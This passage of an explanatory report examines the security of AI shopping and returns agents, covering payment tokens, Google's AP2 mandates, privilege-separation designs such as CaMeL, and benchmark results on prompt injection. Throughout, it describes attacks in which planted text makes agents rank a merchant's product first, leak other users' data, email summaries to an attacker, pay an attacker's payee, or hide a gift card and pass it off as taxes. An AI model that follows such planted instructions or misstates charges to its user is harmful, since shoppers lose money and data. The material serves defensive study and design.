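
The dispute also makes narrower access harder to introduce. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and Meta has said that the agent's browsing "will appear as your activity". A shop can't give an agent fewer powers than the customer if it can't tell the two apart. UCP requires agents to identify themselves, but a maker that expects a shop to block its agent has a reason to have it use the customer's ordinary login instead.

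## Access to payment credentials

A return moves money to the shopper, so a returns agent usually has no reason to hold her card details. When she buys a pair of running shoes for $80, the shop's payment processor keeps a record of the transaction. To refund her, the shop normally refers the processor to that record, and the processor sends the $80 back to the card she used, without her or her agent having to supply the card number again.

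UCP is designed on the same assumption. In UCP, a shop publishes entries called payment handlers, which show which kinds of payment it accepts and how an agent can submit them. Agents need these entries at checkout, but UCP's definition of an order record includes the note "No payment handlers needed post-purchase." Shops that use other systems may have their own requirements.

Where the refund can go also depends on the shop. If a shop refunds only to the original card, an attacker gains nothing by getting the agent to request a different destination. Letting shoppers choose the destination, as Amazon does, helps those who prefer store credit or have closed the card, but it removes that protection.

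To check that the refund has arrived, the agent needs only permission to read the card's transactions, which doesn't let it spend anything.

### Returns that involve a payment

The clearest exception is an exchange for a more expensive item. Suppose the shopper swaps her $80 pair for a $95 pair. UCP's order record can show the extra $15 as a positive amount (refunds are negative), but the order page doesn't specify how the shop would collect it. The shop might charge $15 to the original card, or it might sell her the new pair for $95 and refund $80 when the old pair arrives. In the second case, the agent needs permission to pay $95 rather than $15.

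An agent seldom needs a payment credential to cover return fees, because the shop can subtract them from the refund. If a customer returned an $80 item and the shop charged $7 for the label, she would get $73 back. A carrier might bill separately for collecting the parcel from her home, but she can pay that charge herself or take the parcel to a counter.

A shop may also offer to refund the shopper before the parcel arrives, on condition that it can charge her if the shoes never turn up. It would normally charge a card it already has on file, so the agent only has to accept the terms. If an attacker has given the agent a false return label, the shopper posts her shoes to a stranger, and some weeks later the shop takes back the $80 because it has received nothing. By then she may have forgotten about the return. An agent that always waits for the ordinary refund avoids this late charge, but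 she gets her money later and could still lose the shoes to a false label.

The remaining exception is a refund to another account, perhaps because the shopper has closed the original card or received the shoes as a gift. The shop then needs the other account's details. These are mostly useful for paying money in, although in some countries, including the United States, a fraudster can also try to withdraw money with them. The more direct danger is that planted text makes the agent enter the attacker's account instead of the shopper's. The shopper could type the account number into the shop's page herself in about a minute, and the agent would then not need permission to change where the refund goes.

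Of these cases, only the dearer exchange gives an agent much reason to hold a means of payment.

### Typing a card number into a website

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it the card number, expiry date and security code, which it types into the shop's payment page. This works at almost any online shop, but it is the hardest kind of access to restrict, because the shopper can't limit the number itself to one exchange or to a set amount such as $15. A thief who gets the number can try it at other shops until the shopper notices and cancels the card. The shopper then has to give a new number to every service that bills the card. The agent may also keep the number in its notes, where an attacker could look for it weeks after the exchange.

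In a report published on 22 September 2026, six banks criticised shopping agents that ask customers for card details and enter them directly into websites, and agents that steer people towards payment methods with weaker protections (The Straits Times, *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*). The banks were ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest (PYMNTS, *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side*, 2026).

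An agent could steer its user even without an attacker. The banks point out that the agent's provider may earn a higher commission on some products or payment methods, or spend less on computing (InfoCom, *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI*, 2026). In the shoe exchange, the agent might pay the $15 by a method that makes the charge harder to dispute.

The banks want companies to use payment credentials securely, let others audit that use, and see only the data they need. They also want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority she gave, and what happened before and after the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). For the exchange, such a record would show whether the shopper had agreed to $15 or the agent had exceeded its instructions. The record would be more useful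 to her after a loss than in preventing one, and it would be another store of private information to protect.

The report warns that fraud and disputes could rise, but the banks have not measured an increase. Its principles are voluntary and have no deadline, and the group plans another paper on how to apply them (The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*). Financial technology and payment companies are already going ahead (Pizzolato, 2026, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*). The banks have a commercial interest in how agents pay, since they issue many of the cards that agents might stop using. Still, their objection to raw card numbers is hard to dispute, and the card networks are building their own systems for agents around substitutes for the number.

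JPMorgan Chase, which was not one of the six, has gone further than a warning. By November it was blocking agents from shopping with credit cards that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). A block protects customers who have given an agent more access than they realised, but it can also leave an exchange half finished, with the old pair in the post and the $15 unpaid.

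Many shoppers may not want an agent to pay for them. In PYMNTS research, only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

### The largest loss in a $15 exchange

A card saved at the retailer is safer than a raw card number because the shop usually displays only the last few digits. An attacker who misleads the agent can't use the card at other shops, but he can have the agent spend at that one. He would need the goods sent to an address he controls, and some shops ask for the security code again when the address is new. He may not need a delivery address if the shop emails gift cards.

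The shopper can often remove her saved card before the agent starts. The shop should still be able to refund the original payment, because the processor's record of it is separate from the list of cards in her account, but she should confirm this on the shop's help page first. For a plain refund, removing the card takes away most of the agent's ability to spend without making it worse at handling the return. The agent could still spend any gift-card balance in the account, and the shopper would have to enter her card again for her next purchase.

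A **virtual card** is a separate card number that draws on the shopper's real account and can have its own limit. Stripe issues single-use virtual cards to Meta's agent Muse. Suppose the shopper exchanges her shoes for a pair that is $15 more expensive, and tax brings the charge to $16.20. A card limited to $15 will fail, while a $20 limit covers the tax but adds $5 to the most she could lose. If the new shoes don't fit either, the shop may have to refund part of the price to a card number that no longer works for purchases, so she relies on the card's issuer to pass the money on.

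A **payment token** substitutes for a card number, and its issuer can limit its use by merchant, amount or time. For this exchange, an ideal token would allow only one $15 payment to the shoe shop within the next hour. If the shop doesn't charge her until it dispatches the new pair, the token would need to last longer.

The table gives the largest charge an attacker could cause with each. It assumes that her card has its full $5,000 available, that the limits are exact and that each limited credential works only once. It leaves out anything she later recovers from the bank or the shop.

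| What the agent can use | If the shop bills the $15 difference | If the shop bills $95 and refunds $80 later | Where an attacker could spend it |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No payment credential | $0 | $0 | Nowhere |
| Raw card number | $5,000 | $5,000 | Any shop that accepts the card |
| Card saved at the shop | $5,000 | $5,000 | The shoe shop |
| Single-use virtual card | $15 | $95 | Any shop that accepts it, unless the issuer restricts it |
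| Token for one shop, amount and hour | $15 | $95 | The shoe shop, within the hour |

The return itself is also worth $80, and an attacker may be able to steal that as well. If *C* is the most the agent can charge and *R* is the value of the goods or refund at stake, then:

largest loss = *C* + *R*

When the shop bills only the difference, the shopper could lose $5,080 if the agent has a raw card number, $95 if it has the token, and $80 if it has no payment credential and she pays the $15 herself. Using the token instead of the card number therefore reduces the possible loss by $4,985. When the shop bills the full price first, the possible loss with the token rises to $175, because she could lose both the $95 payment and the $80 refund.

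The return accounts for less than 2% of the largest loss when the agent has the raw card number, but 84% when it has the $15 token. A maker that has already replaced the card number with a tightly limited token will therefore gain more from protecting the refund destination and the return label than from restricting payments further.

For a single exchange, the shopper could simply pay the $15 on the shop's own page. A token makes more sense for frequent exchanges.

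### How an agent gets a token

The payment company Adyen offers single-use tokens for purchases made through UCP. Adyen's *AI agent API integration with UCP* sets out the process, in which the "platform" is again the agent's maker:

1. The platform opens a checkout session for the chosen items.
2. Adyen checks the stock, tax and delivery cost with the shop and returns the total.
3. The platform shows the total to the shopper, who enters her payment details.
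4. The platform sends those details to Adyen with identifiers for the session and the shop.
5. Adyen returns a token that works only for that session and that shop.
6. The platform submits the token, and Adyen authorises the payment and places the order.

The language model does not need to see the card number, since the platform's other software can exchange it for a token. A thief who copied the token could not use it at an electronics shop. Adyen tells platforms to send every request from a secure server and never to put their own access key in text the agent can read.

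The platform's servers still handle the card number in step 4, so a break-in there could expose many customers' cards at once. Adyen strongly recommends an extra layer of encryption for this message. Adyen also accepts a network token, which is a substitute for the card number issued through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. A platform that uses one may not need the original number.

The token also doesn't protect against a bad choice the agent has already made. If planted text leads the agent to put a $300 coat in the session, and the shopper enters her details without noticing the total, Adyen will issue a valid token for the coat. The process is designed for purchases, so a shop using it for an exchange might well have to sell her the new pair for $95 and handle the $80 refund separately.

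Visa and Mastercard are both building systems for agents around tokens, authenticated agents and transactions that the customer has permitted, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce*. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in April 2025. Its chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, told FinAi News that the tokens follow the permissions a consumer sets and that each transaction is traceable to a specific agent (*Mastercard chief digital officer on scaling its Agent Pay solution*). Banks in several European countries have completed live purchases under controlled conditions, with customers confirming their identity by passkey, a login method that replaces the password with a cryptographic key (Biometric Update's *Identity sector moves to close trust gap in agentic commerce*). These trials show that the payments can go through, but not how well the system holds up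 against attempts to mislead the agent.

Limiting a token to one merchant helps only if the merchant is genuine. The Green Sheet, a trade magazine for the payments industry, reports that the scam-detection service Ask Silver found fraudulent sites posing as established British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. If an agent obtained a token for such a site, only the fraudster could charge it.

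Returns have an advantage here because the shopper has already paid the real shop. A processor could compare the merchant on the original payment with the merchant requesting the extra $15, and refuse the charge if they differ. This check wouldn't work everywhere, since a large retailer may take payments through several companies, but it would catch a fake "exchange page" linked from an attacker's email, which is probably the more likely trick in a return.

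### Open and closed mandates in AP2

Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), whose *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible". It therefore requires designers to treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker, so protection has to come from other software that checks what the agent submits.

Those checks use mandates, which are signed records of what the shopper has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what she is buying and a payment mandate covers the payment. Each can be open or closed. An **open mandate** sets limits within which the agent may act later, such as a maximum amount and a permitted payee. A **closed mandate** approves one particular checkout or payment.

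Suppose the shopper wants the agent to complete the exchange while she is at work. Leaving out some of the technical detail, it would go like this:

1. On a screen that the agent can't control, she approves open mandates that allow a payment of up to $15 to the shoe shop for the dearer pair. They include the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them.
2. The shop prepares the exchange and signs its details.
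3. The agent signs closed mandates for this checkout and payment. Each contains a hash of the matching open mandate. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if anyone alters the data.
4. The shop checks that the closed checkout mandate matches its latest version of the order.
5. The payment processor and the company holding her payment credentials check the signatures, the amount and the payee.
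6. The company holding her credentials releases a payment token to the shop.

If planted text makes the agent ask for $500 or name another payee, the request fails the check in step 5. An attacker who copies the payment mandate can't use it to buy different shoes, because the mandate refers to one checkout.

The mandates can also protect some of the shopper's privacy. If she has told the agent she would accept either of two styles, the shop needs to see only the one that applies to this order. AP2 requires selective disclosure, which lets the agent reveal part of a signed record while the recipient can still verify the signature.

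An attacker might get around AP2's limit by persuading the agent to approve three separate $15 checkouts under the same open mandate, for a total of $45. AP2 forbids the agent to sign overlapping closed mandates unless it has received receipts showing that the earlier ones were rejected. But this rule relies on the agent, which the protocol otherwise treats as a possible attacker. Card networks, processors and the company holding the credentials "MAY" reject the extra mandates, which in a technical standard means the check is optional. The shopper can count on losing no more than $15 only if at least one of these companies tracks what the agent has already spent.

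None of the threats AP2 lists in this document concerns a refund. In the exchange, the mandates would limit the extra payment but not stop the agent from sending the old shoes to a false address.

### A test with basketball shoes

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested how prompt injection affects an agent that uses AP2. They built a shopping system with four agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system used an earlier set of AP2 mandates (intent, cart and payment) and the version of the protocol in which the shopper is present to approve each mandate. Every request was for outdoor basketball shoes.

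The researchers posed as a dishonest merchant and hid instructions in a product description, such as an order to rank the product first. The agent ranked suitable shoes first in ten trials without hidden text, but ranked the merchant's product first in all ten trials with it. In six of those ten, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request, such as a preferred brand. The other four were less clear because the merchant's product partly fitted the request.

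In another ten trials, the researchers played a dishonest user who typed instructions directly into the system to get someone else's details. The system exposed another user's data in two trials and made a partial attempt to retrieve it in three more. In one typical failure, the agent accepted the user's claim to be someone else and fetched that person's data without checking again.

Ten trials show that both failures can happen but are too few to measure how often. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 69% to 100% for ten successes out of ten, and about 3% to 56% for two out of ten. Those ranges apply only to this 2025 model, this request and the researchers' prompts.

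The ranking test also did not demonstrate a theft. The researchers counted a success when the planted product ranked first, whether or not anyone bought it. In their system, the shopper would still have had to approve the cart and sign for the payment. A hurried shopper might accept the top result, but the test didn't measure that.

Debi and colleagues conclude that signed mandates ensure the system carries out a transaction correctly but do not protect the decision behind it. AP2's document largely supports this conclusion. It lists bad product choices caused by prompt injection among its threats, and states that the constraints keep the worst-case effects "strictly bounded" even when the model chooses badly. The constraints do limit financial loss well, apart from the problem of repeated payments. A planted product could cost the shopper $15 and leave her with shoes she didn't want, but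 it could not give the attacker the other $4,985 on her card.

A spending limit would not have prevented the data leak, because the attacker made no payment. The leak also had little to do with AP2's signatures. The researchers' system let a language model decide whose records to fetch, and any returns agent built that way could leak addresses and order histories. The researchers recommend checking such requests outside the model. In a returns agent, ordinary software could take the customer's identity from her login and ignore anything in the conversation about who she is.

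The ranking attack matters less in a return when the shopper knows what she wants. If her mandate names the exact shoe and size, a seller can't use planted text to substitute his own product. But the agent then has to check with her if that size is sold out, and a broader mandate that allows "a similar pair" would let planted text influence the choice again.

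## Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

Suppose the shopper gives her returns agent only narrow credentials: a token for reading her mail, a token for managing orders at the shoe shop and a payment token for $15. While looking for the receipt, the agent opens the attacker's false delivery notice. Each token limits what the agent can do at one service, but the model that has just read the notice controls all three. Without exceeding its permissions, it could put a login code from the mailbox into a web address, cancel next week's delivery or spend the $15. Limiting the order token to a single return would prevent the cancellation but not the theft of the code.

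A maker can reduce this danger by isolating parts of the system from each other, so that an attacker who controls one does not control the others. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2003 design for operating systems. In that design, one trusted process held the sensitive powers, and the processes exposed to outsiders could use them only through a narrow interface. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a version for language models in which one model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and another has tools but never reads that text.

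### A shoe return in three parts

Nobody appears to sell a returns agent built in this way, so the design here is an illustration.

| Part | What it reads | Credentials it holds | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, a language model | One email at a time | None | An order number, a date and a retailer |
| Checker, ordinary code | The reader's three values and the retailer's record | Tokens for reading mail and orders | A confirmed order |
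| Actor, a language model or ordinary code | The shopper's request and the confirmed order | A returns-only token | A return request to the shop |

The running shoes would go back like this:

1. The shopper asks the agent to return the blue running shoes. Her request goes to the checker and the actor.
2. The checker searches her mailbox and finds the four genuine messages and the false delivery notice. It gives them to the reader one at a time.
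3. For each message, the reader fills in the order number, the order date and a retailer from a fixed list of 20. It has no tools and no internet connection. It also starts afresh with each message, so planted text can't stay in its memory.
4. The checker rejects any value that has the wrong form. At this shop, an order number must have five digits.
5. The checker fetches the order from the retailer. It continues only if the order belongs to the shopper, has the same date and includes the blue shoes.
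6. The checker gives the actor the order number and the shop's code for the blue pair. It leaves out the product title, which an outside seller may have written.
7. The actor opens the return. Its token allows a refund only to the original card.
8. The shop sends the return label directly to the shopper.

The false notice may still mislead the reader. But the reader can't open web addresses, so it can't follow an instruction to open one containing the shopper's recent orders. If it writes her home address in the order-number field, the checker rejects the entry because it isn't five digits.

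The attacker can still choose among 730 million answers, the number of combinations of five digits, 365 possible dates and 20 retailers. That choice carries about 29 bits of information, less than four characters of ordinary text, which is too little for an instruction. Once the checker has consulted the retailer's record, the attacker can choose at most among those of the shopper's 120 real orders that include the blue shoes.

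The actor may not need a language model. If the shop offers a command for opening returns, a few lines of ordinary code can send the order number and item code. A model is more useful when the actor has to navigate a website, but the model then also reads the shop's pages, including any text sellers have put there.

This design can't handle every return. It doesn't work with shops outside the list of 20 or shops that have no record the checker can read. If the shoes arrive damaged and the shop offers a partial refund by email, the offer doesn't fit into the three fields, so the shopper has to deal with it herself. Shops would also have to issue the returns-only token. Until they do, the actor may need a logged-in session, which would let it do almost anything in the shop account, though it still couldn't access the mailbox.

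### A plausible but wrong value

An attacker who can't give the agent instructions can still give it false information. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that their design will stop misinformation or deception.

Suppose the shopper bought the same blue shoes a year ago and the order is still in her history. A dishonest marketplace seller who knows the old order number puts it in a convincing email with the correct date. The order is hers, and the date and item match, so it passes every check. If the agent opens the return on that order, the shop may refuse it as too late. The checker could avoid this by looking for other matching orders and asking the shopper to choose.

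Dates can cause a similar problem. The return window often runs from delivery, and a retailer's record may not include the delivery date. If the agent takes that date from an email, a seller can send a notice with a date three weeks too early. The agent then tells the shopper that the window has closed, and the seller keeps her $80. A simple remedy is for the agent to submit the request anyway and let the shop decide whether it is late.

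An attacker can also send dozens of messages with conflicting order numbers. A careful checker would prompt the shopper to resolve each conflict, until using the agent was more trouble than handling the return herself. These checks also don't apply to a fake return label that the attacker emails directly to her.

These attacks can still make her lose the refund or the shoes, but they don't give the attacker her login codes, order history or the use of her card. An attacker who controlled a single all-purpose agent might get those too.

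### Numbers and fixed choices instead of text

The reader's three fields are an example of what Jacob and colleagues call type-directed privilege separation. In their design, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and a privileged model chooses the actions. The quarantined model can pass only four types of data to the privileged one: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the designer has vetted. A message may contain several values, but the designer limits the length of any list of values so an attacker can't spell out an instruction in a long series of numbers.

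An order number fits these rules only if it is all digits, but a checker could also accept one with letters if it matches a short fixed pattern or appears in a list of the shopper's real orders.

The researchers tested the idea on three agents, each in an ordinary version and an isolated one:

| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, isolated | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, isolated |
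|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent had to find and buy products for 500 requests. An attacker added text to a review, claiming the product was banned and telling the agent to leave the page. In the isolated version, the quarantined model reduced each review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model received only the median scores and the number of reviews. A seller could still raise the scores with enough fake praise, but couldn't give the agent orders through reviews.

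The isolated shopping agent lost no measurable ability. The two versions differed by 0.6 points, or three requests out of 500, though both failed at most of the tasks. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often when isolated, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports. A routine return resembles the calendar task, since a few dates and choices give the agent almost everything it needs. A dispute over damaged shoes is more like a bug report because it depends more on a description in ordinary language.

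Each test used one fixed attack, so the zeros alone are weak evidence. The better reason to expect protection is that a number from 0 to 10 can't contain a command, however cleverly the attacker writes the review. But designing the fields takes work. Finding a suitable set for bug reports required considerable testing. Running a second model also adds to the cost.

### CaMeL's fixed program

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps all outside text away from the planning model. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on the system, describes how it works. The planning model, called the privileged model, reads only the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined model with no tools extracts values from outside text when the program calls for them. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each value with its source and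 with who may read it. Before each action, the interpreter checks those labels against a policy and allows or refuses the action.

For the shoes, a much simplified program might be:

```python
email = find_email("running shoes")
order = extract(email, "order number")
open_return(order, item="blue running shoes",
            refund_to="original card")
```

Planted text can change the value of `order`, but it can't add a command to forward a password reset. A policy could also refuse any return whose refund destination came from an email. If the program has branches, though, false information can affect which one it takes. For example, if the program asks for store credit when the return window has closed, a forged date could trigger that request.

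Unlike the three-part design, CaMeL can carry free text as long as the privileged model never reads it. For example, the program could relay a seller's partial refund offer to the shopper word for word, but the privileged model couldn't read the offer and change its plan in response.

Agents complete far fewer tasks with this protection. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on simulated banking, travel and workplace-messaging tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. With CaMeL, attacks succeeded at most 1.8% of the time, even when they were tailored to the target. For GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL cut the success rate of the benchmark's standard attack from 58.6% to zero. However, even when there was no attack, the models completed only 26% to 53% of their tasks with CaMeL, compared with 63% to 90% without it.

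CaMeL protection seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for systems in which one agent delegates work to others. On a benchmark of professional tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL protection reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers first had to add full descriptions of the data each tool returns, because the privileged model writes its program before it sees any of that data. An agent's maker could write such descriptions for a retailer's published interface, but a website that changes its layout every few months would be much harder to describe.

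Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a way for attacks to get past the isolation. They asked a system of three agents, all running CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The first agent fetched the records, which contained planted text, and a coordinating agent put the summary into a written request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it emailed the summary to the attacker as well as the colleague.

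A returns agent could fail in the same way if its mail reader sent the actor a note such as "Return order 58213, and see the seller's message below". To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues gave each request two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for outside data that the receiving agent's planner can't read. In their tests, average attack success fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and to zero with the separate channels. The separate channels reduced completion of professional tasks by another 3.2 points.

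These attacks could not measure any benefit from CaMeL for GPT-5.5, the most resistant model, because none of them succeeded against it even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity to better ones. They ran CaMeL without any of its policies on data, so the results show how well the fixed program works by itself.

### Refunds that need a code from the mailbox

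CaMeL did far worse on tasks closer to a return. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 tasks, 20 of them in a simulated shop where the agent can also use email, a bank account and the web. The shopping tasks take an average of 9.3 steps, and several involve refunds. In one, the agent has to check the rating of some shoes the user bought that day and request a refund if it is below 4.0. The shop may then ask for a one-time code, which it emails to the user.

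CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the 12 models tested. Its attack success rate was also zero, but this is little evidence of security because the agent completed no tasks. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded.

Li, Wen and colleagues blame the fixed program. The user doesn't mention a code when requesting a refund, so the privileged model doesn't include a step for fetching one. When the shop asks for the code, the agent can't add that step, because CaMeL removes the ability to add steps in response to outside text. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required such a change of plan, which helps explain the better results there.

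A maker whose agent handles only returns could avoid part of this problem by writing the program in advance, with a branch for shops that send codes. The reader would extract a six-digit number from a message that arrived within a few minutes of the shop's request, and the checker would pass it to the shop. This would restore the refund step, but the reader would now handle the kind of code that can open the shopper's account. The checker must therefore send the code only to that shop and reject any code meant for a password reset.

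A general assistant can't prepare in this way for every errand. In AgentDyn, legitimate outside text contains instructions the agent needs to follow, such as a request to log in first. Defences that remove suspicious text also remove some of these instructions. With one such filter, ProtectAI, GPT-4o completed no tasks.

### Tests with attacks that adapt

AgentDyn's standard attack uses fixed wording, which a defence may learn to recognise. Ma and colleagues added an adaptive attacker. For six rounds, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, analyses which planted texts have worked, then writes and tries a new one. It is given only how often each text succeeded, not which defence the agent uses. A thief diverting payments to his own account could get the same information by counting his successes.

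The results for the 20 shopping tasks, with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, include these:

| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed without an attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | Nothing | 35% | 28.9% | 40.6% |
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that look like attacks | 40% | 0% | 13.3% |
| DataFilter | Uses a model to remove planted instructions | 20% | 7.8% | 10.6% |
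| Progent | Limits which tools the agent may call | 0% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| DRIFT | Plans the steps, then checks departures from the plan | 10% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that come from outside text | 35% | 4.4% | 4.4% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but not the adaptive ones. In a banking example, the adaptive attacker hid a change of payee in an ordinary-looking invoice. No sentence in it read like a command to the agent, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker. A forged return notice with a new refund account could work the same way.

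ROPE gave the best balance between completing tasks and resisting attacks in the shop. With a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it also kept task completion at the undefended level of 15%, while adaptive attack success fell from 38.9% to 2.2%. Some of the people who built ROPE also built this test, so independent results would be more convincing. With 20 tasks, one task makes a difference of five percentage points. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on these tasks because it needs extensive policies written for each setting.

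For a return, ROPE's rule would suit the refund destination, which should come from the shopper and never from an email, but not the order number, which the shopper wants the agent to find in her email. A developer has to decide which values the agent may take from outside text and how to check them.

### Which returns can be isolated

Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much they depend on outside text. In a **fully specified** task, the user's request states the action and its details. In a **parameter-open** task, the user names the action but leaves some details, such as an amount or a recipient, for the agent to find in that text. In an **action-open** task, outside text determines what the agent should do.

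Attacks usually succeed more often when the user leaves more of the task unspecified. Across all of AgentDyn, adaptive attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 26% of the time on fully specified tasks, 69% on parameter-open tasks and 82% on action-open tasks. Success rates on the shopping tasks follow the same order, but the comparison is weak because only one of those tasks is action-open.

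Returns can fall into any of the three categories:

| Category | What the shopper might ask | How far isolation works |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | "Return the blue pair from order 58213 and refund my card" | The actor needs no email |
| Parameter-open | "Return the blue running shoes I bought last month" | The reader supplies an order number and date, and the checker confirms them |
| Action-open | "Do whatever the shop's email says to get my money back" | Somebody has to read the email and decide what to do |

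The first request gives an attacker the least opportunity, but the shopper has to find the order number herself. The second saves her that work and still fits the three-part design. For the third, a maker could turn a few common situations into fixed choices, such as "send photographs" or "accept a partial refund", and ask the shopper before acting on any of them, but it can't list every request a shop might make.

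Even a fully specified task can leave room for manipulation. Ma and colleagues classify refunding poorly rated shoes as fully specified because the user has stated the condition and the action. If the rating comes from reviews, a rival seller could lower it with false ones, and the agent would then return shoes the shopper likes while following her instructions exactly.

A return can also change category after it begins. The shopper asks for a simple refund, and two days later the shop emails to offer an exchange or to say that the shoes look worn. An isolated agent should then stop and show her the message. An all-purpose agent might be able to reply by itself, which is more convenient but gives a dishonest seller a chance to direct it.

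### Separate browser sessions

A single browser agent may be able to use every account the shopper is logged in to. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that several browsers with built-in agents automatically reused the user's cookies when the agent opened a page. The company's researchers could plant instructions on one site that made the agent collect private data from another site, where the user was logged in, and send it out. They did not name the products because the makers had declined to coordinate disclosure.

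They also made an agent log its user into an account the attacker controlled, without the user noticing. A shopper making a return might then enter her address or card details into the attacker's shop account.

Trail of Bits' short-term remedy is to run the agent in a separate browser, with none of the user's cookies, history or stored data. This prevents text planted on a carrier's tracking page from leading the agent into the shopper's mailbox, but the agent also can't open her order page until she logs in again there. The extra login is a minor inconvenience for a shopper who returns something twice a year, but it would annoy someone who sends clothes back every week, especially if each shop also requires a code.

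The company also suggests giving the agent a separate tool for each service, such as one for Gmail, instead of a general tool that can reach them all. This would work for the largest retailers, but an agent would need dozens of tools and could do little at a shop that has no dedicated tool.

Its longer-term proposal extends the same-origin policy, a rule that has long restricted one website's access to another's data in a browser. The software would keep a list of the sites whose content has entered the agent's conversation:

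- With no site on the list, the agent can make requests freely.
- With one site on the list, it can contact only that site.
- With two or more, it can't make any requests, because nobody can tell which site influenced the model.

Under this rule, a single agent would be blocked early in the shoe return, because after reading the receipt in the mailbox it could contact only the mail provider's site and couldn't open the shop's order page. The three-part design fits the rule better, since the reader sees only mail and the actor deals only with the shop. The maker would still need an exception for the confirmed order number, which came from an email.

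### Limits on where data can go

Another approach lets the agent read everything but limits what it can send. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode works this way and disables some functions as a result.

Such limits can have gaps, like the one a researcher found in July 2026 in Claude's restrictions on web addresses. Data could also leak in many other ways. For example, Trail of Bits leaked data by looking up nonexistent addresses under an approved site's name, and by searching for unusual terms whose use an attacker could monitor.

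For a returns agent, the strictest useful rule would let the actor contact only the shoe shop. The actor could then open the return, but it could not book a pickup with the carrier or complete a return that the shop handles through another company's website. The maker can add those addresses one at a time, but each will restore some function and create another route through which data could leak. A leak would also do less harm in the three-part design than with a single agent, because the actor has never read the mailbox. If planted text on the shop's pages took control of the actor, the actor could reveal only what its token lets it see, ideally the details of one order.

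## Approval by the shopper and responsibility for losses

Some decisions still go to the shopper, however well the maker separates the parts of a returns agent. If she must approve the return before the agent submits it, she may catch an attack that got past every other defence, but only if the screen shows what the attacker changed and she reads it.

### What the approval screen has to show

For the $80 running shoes, the screen needs five lines:

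| What the shopper sees | What she could catch |
|---|---|
| Item: one pair of blue running shoes, size 7 | The wrong pair |
| Refund amount: $80 | An unexpected fee or a partial refund |
| Refund destination: the card she paid with | The attacker's account, or store credit she didn't want |
| Parcel address: the shoe shop's returns centre, in full | A false return label |
| New charges: none | An extra purchase |

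Software that the agent can't alter has to display these lines. If the agent writes the summary, planted text can make it describe a legitimate return while it submits a different one. The app should instead take each value from the request about to go to the shop, and the shop should refuse any request that differs from the one the shopper approved. AP2's signed mandates do much the same for payments.

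The parcel's destination address is the hardest detail for shoppers to check, because few of them know where a retailer keeps its warehouse. The app could compare the address with the one in the retailer's own records and warn the shopper if the two differ. This won't work for marketplace sellers who take returns at home and have no address on record.

Some attacks never appear on the approval screen. An attacker who wants the shopper's order history can get the agent to send it out while searching for the receipt, before the shopper has anything to approve. If a seller misleads the agent into treating the return window as closed, the agent won't prepare a return for the shopper to approve.

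### A gift card hidden in the total

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks that imagined the mass refund fraud, also devised a scenario in which the shopper approves a theft. An attacker sets up a website of discount codes and hides instructions in it. A shopping agent visits the site to look for a coupon and follows the instructions. It adds a $100 digital gift card addressed to the attacker to the basket and marks the card as hidden. If the approval screen shows only the total, the agent can explain the extra $100 as taxes or fees.

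The scenario is hypothetical, but it applies easily to an exchange. Suppose the shop charges the shopper $95 for the new shoes, or $102.60 with tax, and will later refund $80 for the old ones. Adding a $10 gift card to the basket raises the total to $112.60. A shopper who doesn't know the tax rate or the delivery charge might well approve that.

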